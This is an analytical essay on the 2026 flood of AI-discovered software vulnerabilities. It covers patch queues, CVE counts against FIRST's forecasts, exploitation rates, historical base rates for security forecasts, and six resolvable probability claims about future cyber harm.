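*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) found 25 names for the flood of flaws and reports that security specialists had used "vulnpocalypse" for months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Wall Street Journal chose "Bugmageddon", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". The boldest of these warnings came on 14 November from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, who wrote that a "vulnerability tsunami" was "just a few months" away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

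Some officials dislike the word. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at the US agency CISA, told a conference in August about a speaker who wanted to "kill" it because it was inaccurate. Cerkovnik considered the threat serious, but objected that a silly name makes it harder to act on and makes it sound as if nobody can solve it.

### Patching as a queue

An AI model can find a flaw in minutes, but removing it from every computer can take months. Somebody has to confirm the report, write a fix and publish it. Each organisation then has to test the fix and install it. Work queues at each of these steps, and the wait grows sharply as the workload approaches capacity.

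Suppose a company's team can test and install 120 patches a month. If patches arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to installation, in months:

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Patches arriving per month | Average time to install |
|---|---|
| 60 | half a day |
| 100 | 1.5 days |
| 115 | 6 days |
| 119 | 30 days |
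| 120 or more | grows without limit |

The team can handle 120 patches a month. It copes easily with 100 but is in serious trouble at 119. If arrivals double to 200, it falls behind by 80 a month, and after a year 960 patches are waiting. If arrivals then drop back to 100, the team can clear only 20 waiting patches a month, so it needs four years to catch up. One year of doubled arrivals can therefore mean five years of backlog, which is one way to read Healey's forecast.

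Several queues of security reports overflowed in 2026. On 26 October the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped taking reports of low and medium severity in private and asked people to post them publicly so that more volunteers could help. More than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years fell below high severity, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for checking important software with Mythos Preview, but only 126 had become CVEs when the security company VulnCheck published its mid-year report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Some of the rest may not have deserved a CVE, and others were probably waiting to be checked. Analysts were already behind in 2025, when the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product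 details to CVE entries, fully analysed only about 28% of new ones, according to an analysis quoted by Trend Micro (2026).

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) called this limit a "human-coordination floor". Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) added that the number of published flaws often dips only because people are ill or on holiday.

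Organisations can shorten the queue by hiring, as Bank of America did when it brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They can also install many fixes at once. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of work by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, noted in July that software makers were putting more fixes into each update but not releasing updates more often. Installing one update with 1,400 fixes takes far less work than installing 1,400 separate updates. Firefox has since begun releasing updates more often, so this saving may not last.

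The best remedy is to patch the most urgent flaws first. If attackers use about 1.4% of flaws, only about three of the company's 200 monthly patches are urgent, and a team that could recognise them would have plenty of time. In June, CISA applied this idea to federal agencies by replacing a flat 14-day limit with rules based on risk. An agency now asks whether the internet can reach the affected system, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. For the worst combination of answers, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check for intruders. But somebody has to suffer an attack before a flaw counts as "known to be used", so the method can't protect the first victims.

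### Scoring FIRST's forecast

Few of these warnings contain a number, but FIRST published a forecast that can be checked against the actual total. On 11 February 2026 it forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, FIRST gave a total above 117,673 a 5% probability.

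The top of this interval is almost four times the bottom, though the same method had missed the 2025 total by only 7.48%. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) explained that FIRST designed its new model to show the range of possible outcomes, not just to get close with a single number. The interval looks too wide to be useful for planning, but FIRST also called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 realistic.

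In the first four months of 2026, the number of CVEs published was close to the pace implied by FIRST's median forecast of 59,427 for the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) counted 20,293 by the end of April, and a third of the median is 19,809. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, instead compared the count with monthly forecasts that add up to only 43,757 for the year, and so reported an overshoot of 46%. FIRST's June update used the same comparison and raised the annual forecast to about 66,000. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought that the published median was already wrong.

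The forecast had failed by late September, when the count passed 66,000. CISA reported more than 67,000 new CVEs at that point, and experts projected 96,000 for the year, according to Greig. The count passed that projection about seven weeks later. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, and CVE.ICU, another tracker, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

The year's total depends on the pace of its last 48 days. *2026年12月2日の脆弱性* (2026) and *2026年12月4日の脆弱性* (2026), daily pages from the Japanese tracker 脆弱性ウォッチ, listed 523 and 529 new entries. CVEFeed, a similar service, showed 445 for Friday 6 November. All three counts are from weekdays, and Gamblin found that weekends bring only 8.1% of publications, so the table converts the counts to an average over the whole week.

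| Assumed pace | CVEs per day | Year-end total, from CVE.ICU's count | Year-end total, from VulnCheck's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 2026 up to mid-November | 310 | 112,500 | 115,100 |
| 6 November | 346 | 114,300 | 116,800 |
| 2 and 4 December | 409 | 117,300 | 119,900 |
| Late September to mid-November | about 610 | 126,900 | 129,500 |

The last row is probably too high, because CISA's count may have been some weeks old when it came out. The December pace is the most recent and puts the total within 2% of FIRST's upper limit, just under it on one count and just over it on the other. Microsoft's monthly release on 8 December could push both over, but the Christmas holidays will have the opposite effect, so it is too close to call whether the total will stay within FIRST's interval. The total will be nearly twice FIRST's median forecast. FIRST also forecast a median of 51,018 for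 2027, which would require the count to fall by more than half.

FIRST's model learned from past publication trends, which contained nothing like the AI models of 2026. The wide February interval allowed for that kind of surprise. The June revision had four more months of data but was further from the outcome than the top of that interval.

### What else raised the count

Much of the early growth had little to do with AI. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, had long published advisories about flaws without CVE numbers, and it began adding the numbers in bulk. Gamblin found that GitHub's CVEs rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they added about 4,300 CVEs, two thirds of the excess over the monthly forecasts.

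The Linux project also inflates the total, because it assigns a CVE to nearly every bug fix, even when nobody has shown that the bug affects security. Trend Micro put the exploitation rate of these CVEs at about 0.02%. The total also grows because there is more software every year, some of it written by AI.

This housekeeping can't explain the increase in the second half of the year. Gamblin's revised forecast for August was 5,499 CVEs, assuming that GitHub and VulnCheck kept up their new pace. Google counted 10,740. Google's counts run higher than Gamblin's, by 18% in January, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Microsoft had published about 100 flaws a month before June. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's research arm.

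AI's share of this growth is uncertain. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI search caused "a majority" of it, but VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI in the first six months. That is about 3% of the total at close to 200 CVEs a day, the pace that Cisco Talos' *dont swing at everything* (2026) gives for the end of June. Most reports probably don't mention whether the finder used AI, so "a majority" is an informed judgment, not a count. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. If Bressers is right, most AI-found flaws therefore came from the many other people and companies now searching with such tools.

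### How many flaws attackers use

FIRST said in June that the large number of disclosures had not increased the number of flaws that attackers use. That was a fair description at the time, but it has since become less accurate.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +134% |
| Exploited flaws counted by Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | +67% |
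| Additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws | 224 | 324 by 27 November | +45% |

The CISA figures come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The 224 probably covers the same months of 2025, since Trend Micro gave 245 for the full year. Cisco Talos counted only 13% growth in additions to the list at mid-year, and Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reported 37% growth in October. FIRST had projected 290 to 300 additions for all of 2026, which has also proved too low.

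Both sides of the argument cite the share of software flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws, a share that has stayed stable, and 1.3% of those credited to AI (14 of 1,061). FIRST's data suggest that attackers eventually exploit about 5% of all published CVEs. If the total number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many flaws, so the stable share is less reassuring than people often suggest. VulnCheck's own list gained 1,363 entries by mid-November.

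Attackers are also getting faster. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. This is so much longer than Healey's three hours that the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Part of the difference may be whether working exploit code is public. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that 88% of attacks with such code began within 48 hours of its release. Patching took 243 days on average, so even 120 days was fast enough for the attackers. Organisations were already patching too slowly before the new AI models arrived, and they mostly escaped harm because attackers needed so few flaws.

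Google's analysts thought attackers might be using AI mainly to study patches and announcements to build exploits for n-days (flaws already made public), which is easier than finding new zero-days. This can work against defenders, as it did with a flaw that an AI agent found in software from the security company BeyondTrust. The flaw became public in February. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more were within seven.

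According to Cisco Talos, the number of exploited flaws grows more slowly than the number of known ones because attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they reuse the same ones. Attackers had already used three of Microsoft's 975 flaws in September and one of the 1,415 in October. Those figures cover only attacks before each month's release, so they leave out the n-day attacks that come afterward, which Google worries about most.

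These counts don't measure financial losses, and yearly loss totals normally appear only after the year ends. Healey cited a summary in which several measures of the frequency and severity of cybercrime had roughly doubled since 2025, but it did not separate software flaws from other causes. The Binance theft, for example, apparently began with a hijacked laptop. Insurers face a more immediate problem because they often ask on application forms how quickly a company patches critical flaws. Microsoft's October release alone had 85 of them, and a company that promised to fix each one within a few days might not be able to do so.

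### PHP, the November outages and Linux

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found by auditing the programming language with OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published in December, reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, for fear that attackers would use AI to build exploits before everyone could update. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. This was the closest 2026 came to the conditions for another Slammer, with a serious flaw on a large part of the internet and very little time to patch.

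Patches can also cause damage. In the week before 18 November, Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages. Hendrix and Faler took this as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking things. The timing is suggestive, but large organisations have outages for many reasons. Their explanation is plausible because testing takes up much of a team's capacity, so a team that falls behind on its queue can catch up by testing less, and more of its patches will then fail. If they are right, the flood has already caused serious disruption, even without any attacks.

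Linux has the clearest record of the increase in reported flaws in a single project. Its releases fixed about 500 CVEs each for several years, about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). Reports to the kernel's maintainers rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads kernel development, called the private mailing list for security reports "almost entirely unmanageable". Most of the flaws are minor or are in code for obsolete hardware. By deleting some of that code, including support for ISDN, an old kind of digital telephone line, the maintainers permanently removed its unknown flaws as well as the known ones.

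The first test version of Linux 7.4 was the largest ever, although automated changes accounted for much of its size. In November, after the maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, told him that fixes were now outpacing new reports, Torvalds thought the tide might be starting to turn, but added that most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). The Register reported in its headline that he saw signs the flood had peaked, which is stronger than what he wrote.

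Cisco Talos also expects discoveries to peak. AI models have so far found more flaws of known kinds and no new class, so they are working through a limited stock of old code. Talos compared this with format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for printing. Specialists recognised the class in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 before declining. The comparison suggests that AI discoveries will eventually fall too, but a rise of the same length would last until 2031. Format string flaws were also a single class that programmers could learn to avoid, whereas AI finds many kinds of flaws, and each better model may find some that the last one missed.

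### Grades

This section grades forecasts the same way as earlier warnings of disaster, using "too early" for those whose forecast period has not ended. "Vulnpocalypse" gets two grades because people use the word for both a surge in software flaws and a surge in break-ins.

| Forecast | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven attack could overwhelm any traditional defence by 2025 or 2030 (Healey, 2017) | Did not happen by 2025, too early for 2030 | No attack on that scale |
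| Years of hell before AI defences prevail (Healey, 2026) | Too early | The flood began in 2026 |
| A vulnpocalypse of flaws (many people, 2026) | Happened | CVEs more than doubled, and some maintainers could not handle the reports |
| A vulnpocalypse of break-ins (some of the same people) | Did not happen by early December 2026, but has no deadline | Exploited flaws rose much more slowly than CVEs, and loss totals are not in |
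| About 59,427 CVEs in 2026 (FIRST, February) | Missed | Heading for nearly twice as many |
| Between 30,012 and 117,673 CVEs (FIRST, February) | Too close to call | Heading for 117,000 to 120,000 at the December pace |
| About 66,000 CVEs (FIRST, June) | Missed | Passed by late September |
| Too little time to patch critical infrastructure within months (Clinton, November 2026) | Too early | Its time has hardly begun |
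| AI discoveries will peak and decline (Cisco Talos, October 2026) | Too early | Fixes outpace new reports in one part of Linux |

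## The tally, its base rates and what they imply for AI

Most forecasts about AI are still open, but the older forecasts have had years or decades to come true. The table lists the 24 older forecasts that promised protection against some security problem. The first 13 have countable grades, and the other 11 are unscorable. Only Bill Gates's forecast about spam named a date, so the table gives the grade after five years for the others.

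| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Scope | Date promised | Grade at that date, or after five years | Grade today | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Orange Book's planners | Proven systems will keep clearance levels apart | US military computers | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | None known |
| 1994 | Firewall sellers | The internet is safe for business | Networks behind a firewall | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | To traffic the firewall allows |
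| 1995 | Sun | Java makes virus-free systems possible | Computers running Java | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | None known |
| 1995 | Gosling and McGilton | Java eliminates classes of memory error | Code written in Java | None | Ended | Ended | Unknown |
| Late 1990s | PKI sellers | PKI will stop eavesdropping | Public websites | None | Not reduced | Ended | Possibly to phishing |
| Late 1990s | PKI sellers | PKI will prove identity | Websites and users | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | None known |
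| 1998 | Cowan and colleagues | StackGuard virtually eliminates buffer overflows | Recompiled C programs | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | To other memory attacks |
| 2000 | Analysts | PKI will secure email | Business email | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | None known |
| 2004 | Gates | Spam will be solved | All email | January 2006 | Not reduced | Not reduced | Likely, size unknown |
| 2004 | Microsoft | SP2 will reduce damage from worms | Computers with SP2 | None | Reduced | Reduced | To browsers |
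| 2008 | Nakamoto | Double spending can be prevented without a bank | Bitcoin | None | Ended | Ended | Probably to stolen keys |
| 2019 | Android team | Safe languages for new code drain memory flaws | Android | None | Reduced | Reduced | Unknown |
| By 2020 | Voatz | Blockchain helps make phone voting safe | Elections using its app | None | Not reduced | Not reduced | None known |
| 1979 | Schell | A proven kernel design is penetration-proof | Systems built on it | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
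| Mid-1990s | PKI sellers and lawmakers | Nobody can deny a digital signature | Online contracts | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| 2001 | Australian seller | Nobody can penetrate this firewall | One product | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| 2004 | Gates | People will rely less on passwords | None stated | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| 2008 | Nakamoto | The same claim as for Bitcoin | Small currencies | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
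| 2010s | Cylance | Its antivirus stops over 99% of malicious programs | Its customers | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| By 2018 | Various companies | Blockchain improves aid projects | 43 uses | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| 2018 | Maersk and IBM | A shared ledger makes trade more secure | Container shipping | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| 2019 | Microsoft | Safe languages will do what tools and training could not | None stated | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
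| By 2020 | Everledger | A permanent record secures a diamond's origin | Tracked diamonds | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |
| By 2025 | White House report | Formal methods can eliminate whole classes of bug | None stated | None | Unscorable | Unscorable | Unknown |

The table leaves out six forecasts that named no class of problem. Four were forecasts of rapid change, such as Gartner's that intrusion detection would be obsolete by 2005, and all four failed. The other two were that passwords would stay in use and that old C programs would not be rewritten, and both have held so far. The table also omits Google's security keys, chip cards and Gaynor's query function, because no published forecast preceded them.

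### Base rates

On a strict reading, a forecast succeeds only if the class of problems ended on time. Two of the 13 forecasts met that test, those about memory errors in Java code and double spending of bitcoins. On a generous reading, a forecast succeeds if the class shrank by at least half at any date. That adds the forecasts about eavesdropping, Windows worms and Android's memory flaws, for a total of five.

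Both strict successes were in new systems with no old code to replace. None of the other 11 forecasts came true on time, and those 11 are closer to what people now expect of AI.

Simple division gives success rates of 15% and 38%, but it works badly with few cases. After a single failed forecast, it would put the chance of any later success at zero. A standard remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is

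estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The strict estimate is therefore 3/15, or 20%, and the generous one is 6/15, or 40%.

The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. At a rate of *p*, the probability of *s* successes and *n* − *s* failures is proportional to pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Plotting this against *p* gives a curve that shows how plausible each rate is, and the average rate under that curve is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The intervals below cover the middle 90% of the area under the curve.

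| Reading | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 13 | 20% | 6–39% |
| Generous | 5 of 13 | 40% | 21–61% |

### Which kinds of forecast came true

The table below splits the 13 cases by whether the forecast was narrow or wide and whether the protection was default or optional, to show where the successes were. A narrow forecast concerns one method of attack, such as reading data in transit, and a wide one concerns a general goal, such as safe business or proof of identity. A default protection reaches people who never chose it, while someone has to buy, install or set up an optional one. All the figures use the generous reading.

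| Group | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 of 6 | 75% | 48–95% |
| Wide | 0 of 7 | 11% | 1–31% |
| Default | 5 of 7 | 67% | 40–89% |
| Optional | 0 of 6 | 12.5% | 1–35% |
| Prevention by design | 4 of 10 | 42% | 20–65% |
| Filtering or detection | 1 of 3 | 40% | 10–75% |

All five successes were both narrow and default. Prevention did no better than filtering or detection, but only three cases fall in the filtering and detection group, and the two clearest forecasts about detection, Gartner's and Cylance's, had no usable grade. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the value of prevention.

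The other two contrasts look strong, but whoever sorts the cases already knows how they ended. SP2 counts as narrow because Microsoft aimed mainly at worms, though someone could reasonably call "worms and viruses" wide. Success can also turn an optional protection into a default one, as happened with web encryption.

The delay between invention and effect varied widely. Java's memory protection worked from its first release, and Bitcoin started about two months after Nakamoto's proposal. Rust's first stable version came nine years before Android's 84% fall, and the first commercial stateful firewall came ten years before SP2. Web encryption took effect about 42 years after Kohnfelder's certificates. The median delay was nine years, so a technology that became usable in 2026 would typically show its effect around 2035.

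### Forecasts of disaster

Seven historical forecasts, including the 1970s claim that large programs would collapse without proof, predicted that attackers or errors would win. Three came true, which gives an estimate of 4/9, or 44%, with an interval of 19% to 71%.

The average combines two kinds of forecast with very different records. All three forecasts about what attackers could do came true: worms that spread in minutes, worms that infect millions of machines, and fast worms as a common tool. The estimate for this kind is 4/5, or 80% (47–99%). None of the four forecasts of general breakdown came true, whether from large programs, SATAN, Conficker or an electronic Pearl Harbor, and the estimate for this kind is 1/6, or 17% (1–45%).

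### How far to trust these figures

The sample is small and hand-picked. It favours bold claims by well-known people and companies, because journalists recorded those claims and later writers remembered them. The table below shows how much the estimates change with the choice of cases.

| Choice of cases | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 graded forecasts | 20% | 40% |
| Unscorable forecasts count as failures (24 cases) | 12% | 23% |
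| Security keys, chip cards and the query function count as successes (16 cases) | 28% | 50% |

The disputed grade for Gates's forecast also affects the generous estimate. If "solved" meant that users with a good filter stopped seeing spam, the forecast would count as a late success, and the estimate would rise from 40% to 47%.

The cases also depend on one another. Three forecasts are about PKI and failed or stalled for overlapping reasons, so they carry less information than three unrelated cases would. Weighting the six technologies equally (proof, firewalls, memory protection, PKI, spam controls and blockchain) lowers the generous share from 38% to 31%. The intervals are calculated as if the cases were independent, so the uncertainty is larger than they show.

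Vague claims distort the count in a less obvious way. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, pointed out that a claim that something will happen, with no time limit, can be proved right but never wrong. Anyone who warns that a six-character password will be guessed can always answer that it hasn't been guessed yet. (Herley had used such a password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble.)

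The same problem affects claims that a measure is necessary. VeriSign told businesses that running critical applications securely "requires" a PKI. Refuting that would mean finding a business that is secure without one, but nobody can observe that a business is secure, only that nothing bad has happened to it so far. By contrast, one successful attack refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. Newsham needed only a day to explain how an overflow could get past StackGuard.

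The tally therefore treats forecasters unequally. Claims that a product was enough could be proved wrong, and often were, but no observation could disprove claims that a product was indispensable or that disaster would come some day. Herley adds that security advice piles up as a result, because new attacks can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful about the claims that can be proved wrong. It argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories did and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems did.

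Expecting no large change would have been the most successful way to forecast the outcomes in the table. After five years, or at the promised date, nine of the 13 classes had not been reduced. In 2002 the cryptographer Adi Shamir forecast that "non-crypto security will remain a mess" over the following decade (quoted in Herley's 2016 slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*). His forecast is too vague to grade, but forecasts of that kind usually held.

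### Studies of other technology forecasts

Scored forecasts from other fields help show whether security forecasters are unusually bad. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts that got the timing wrong were as likely to be too early as too late.

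Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon, so something forecast for ten years ahead had to arrive in year 7 to 13. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used a much easier test. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, drawn from sources that included a novel. A statement counted as true if the technology had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world.

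The remaining studies scored famous futurists. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reported how a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in 1967. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, discussed predictions that three science fiction writers had made in their non-fiction about events at least 30 years ahead. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and was much harsher.

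| Study | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology in 2020 | 76% (information 87%, physical 65%) |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Under 50% (computing and communications about 80%) |
| Karnofsky | Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein | 44%, 47%, 32% |
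| Luu | Kurzweil, Kaku, Dixon | 7%, 3%, 10% |
| Security technologies, strict and generous | The 13 graded forecasts | 20% and 40% |

Security forecasters look ordinary by comparison. But the result depends heavily on the grader. Luu rated a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, while Kurzweil's admirers claimed 86% for the same list.

Kott and Perconti's 76% is high because they asked whether a technology existed, not whether it achieved anything. Most of the sellers' forecasts in the security table would pass that test, since firewalls, certificates and shared ledgers all went on sale. People have been fairly good at forecasting which security technologies would exist, but bad at forecasting their effects. AI already finds and repairs flaws, but we can infer little from that about whether the flaws attackers use will become rare.

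### The case that AI is different

A base rate helps only if the new case resembles the old ones, and there is a serious argument that AI does not. Many of the earlier technologies had too few skilled people to write proofs, maintain firewall rules, rewrite old C programs or install patches. AI can do much of this work, and it costs less each year.

Each earlier invention was also a single remedy, while AI can apply all of them. It can write a proof, translate an old program into Rust or replace every unsafe database query. The narrow measures in the table usually worked, and wide forecasts failed partly because nobody had the labour to apply thousands of them. If AI supplies that labour and software makers send out the results as automatic updates, many narrow successes could shrink a wide class of security problems.

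Forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress in security. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reported that they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, apparently because some did not extend the existing trend. They slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, with a median forecast of 88% against a result of 81%.

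The main objection to treating AI as different is that labour was only one of the obstacles. American agencies waived their own security requirements, websites keep passwords beside passkeys, and many old devices go unmaintained. AI does not settle who pays for repairs or make an owner replace a router. Attackers can also use a model that finds flaws, whereas they had no use for a firewall. Sellers of earlier technologies had reasons to think theirs was different too. Schell's reason was that a proved design would resist attacks nobody had thought of.

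The argument deserves some weight. A reasonable guess is a 20% chance that by 2029 AI will have changed the odds for broad classes of security problems as much as its supporters expect.

### Six claims that can be resolved

Each claim below includes a source for the count, a number and a date. The probabilities are judgments that start from the rates in the historical groups and adjust them for evidence about AI.

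| Claim | Starting rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. VulnCheck will count fewer than 884 newly exploited flaws in 2029, its figure for 2025 | 11% (wide forecasts) | 10% |
| 2. Google will count fewer than 60 exploited zero-days in 2028, against 90 in 2025 | 11% (wide forecasts) | 20% |
| 3. Mozilla will publish fewer than 65 Firefox security fixes in the last quarter of 2028, the 2025 rate | 20% (strict) | 25% |
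| 4. CISA will add at least 482 flaws to its exploited list in 2027, twice the 2025 number | 44% (all disaster forecasts) | 40% |
| 5. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028 will exceed $42 billion, twice the 2025 total | 44% (all disaster forecasts) | 50% |
| 6. One cyberattack will cause over $15 billion in damage by the end of 2029, by a government's or insurer's estimate | 17% (general breakdown) | 25% |

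**Claim 1.** *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) provides the baseline. The target is easier than "reduced", because any fall below the 2025 count would meet it. But VulnCheck's list had gained 1,363 entries by mid-November 2026, so the count would have to drop by at least 35% in three years. In the first half of 2026, a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Many of these were in WordPress plugins, which often have only a small team to fix them. The claim might have a 35% chance if AI does change the odds, and perhaps 4% if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives about 10%.

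**Claim 2.** Zero-days should respond sooner, because many of them are in browsers, phones and operating systems whose makers control the code and update it automatically. There is already a faint sign of this. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 128 flaws per half-year were under attack by the day of publication in 2025, and about 116 in the first half of 2026, even though the number of exploited flaws grew. However, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's count at 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024, and describes 60 to 100 as the normal range in recent years. The chance is higher than the base rate, but still only one in five because attackers can also use AI to find zero-days.

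**Claim 3.** Firefox averaged 21.5 fixes a month in 2025 and about 245 in autumn 2026, so the claim requires a 91% fall. In its favour, Mozilla controls all the code, sends out updates by default and plans to have AI check every change before release. Against it, Mozilla's new way of listing flaws raises the count, and better models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did.

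**Claim 4.** This claim tests whether attackers will use far more flaws, not only whether researchers will report more. CISA added 186 flaws in 2024 and 241 in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat*. By 27 November 2026 it had added 324, a pace of about 357 for the year. Reaching 482 would take another 35% growth, less than in 2026 and slightly more than in 2025. The estimate is a little below the base rate because Cisco Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off and because attackers reuse flaws that work.

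**Claim 5.** Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to almost $21 billion in 2025, so the same growth again would take them to the claim's threshold of $42 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was $35 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly, and the threshold is about midway between the two. Many on the panel expected deception, including deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the losses, so better software would do little to prevent them.

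**Claim 6.** Sempere (2026), in *Global Risks Weekly Roundup #16/2026*, reported that forecasters gave a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) to an attack causing more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. If the annual chance stayed at 14%, the chance over three years would be 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. The historical rate for general breakdown is 17%, and an attack of this size would be serious but well short of the disasters that Parker or Panetta described. The 25% estimate for this claim lies between the two rates. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance would not have met the $15 billion threshold.

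These probabilities are consistent with each other only if well-maintained software becomes harder to attack while total harm keeps rising. That may happen because attackers can still use neglected software, stolen passwords and deception.

### What experts and forecasting platforms expect

Experts seem to expect much the same mixture. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between April and July, of 111 people with experience in national security. Of the 42 who completed the cybersecurity section, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence, but 57% expected it to tilt the balance towards attackers. Both can be true, since attackers may gain more than defenders.

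Several respondents thought the danger lay in existing weaknesses, not in new kinds of attack. One expected AI to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Another thought the likeliest victims were small operators of essential services such as water and rural power, who lack money for security. This resembles the historical table, where protection seldom reached people who had to obtain it for themselves. The survey set no date or measure for the shift towards attackers, so nobody can grade that 57%.

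The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in the coming year. That forecast would come true whether AI ended vulnerabilities or overwhelmed defenders.

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) put it at 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% to 35% by that year. This is about twice the historical rate for general breakdown, but the forecast covers far more than cyberattacks, including AI errors in infrastructure and military systems.

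It isn't clear whose forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

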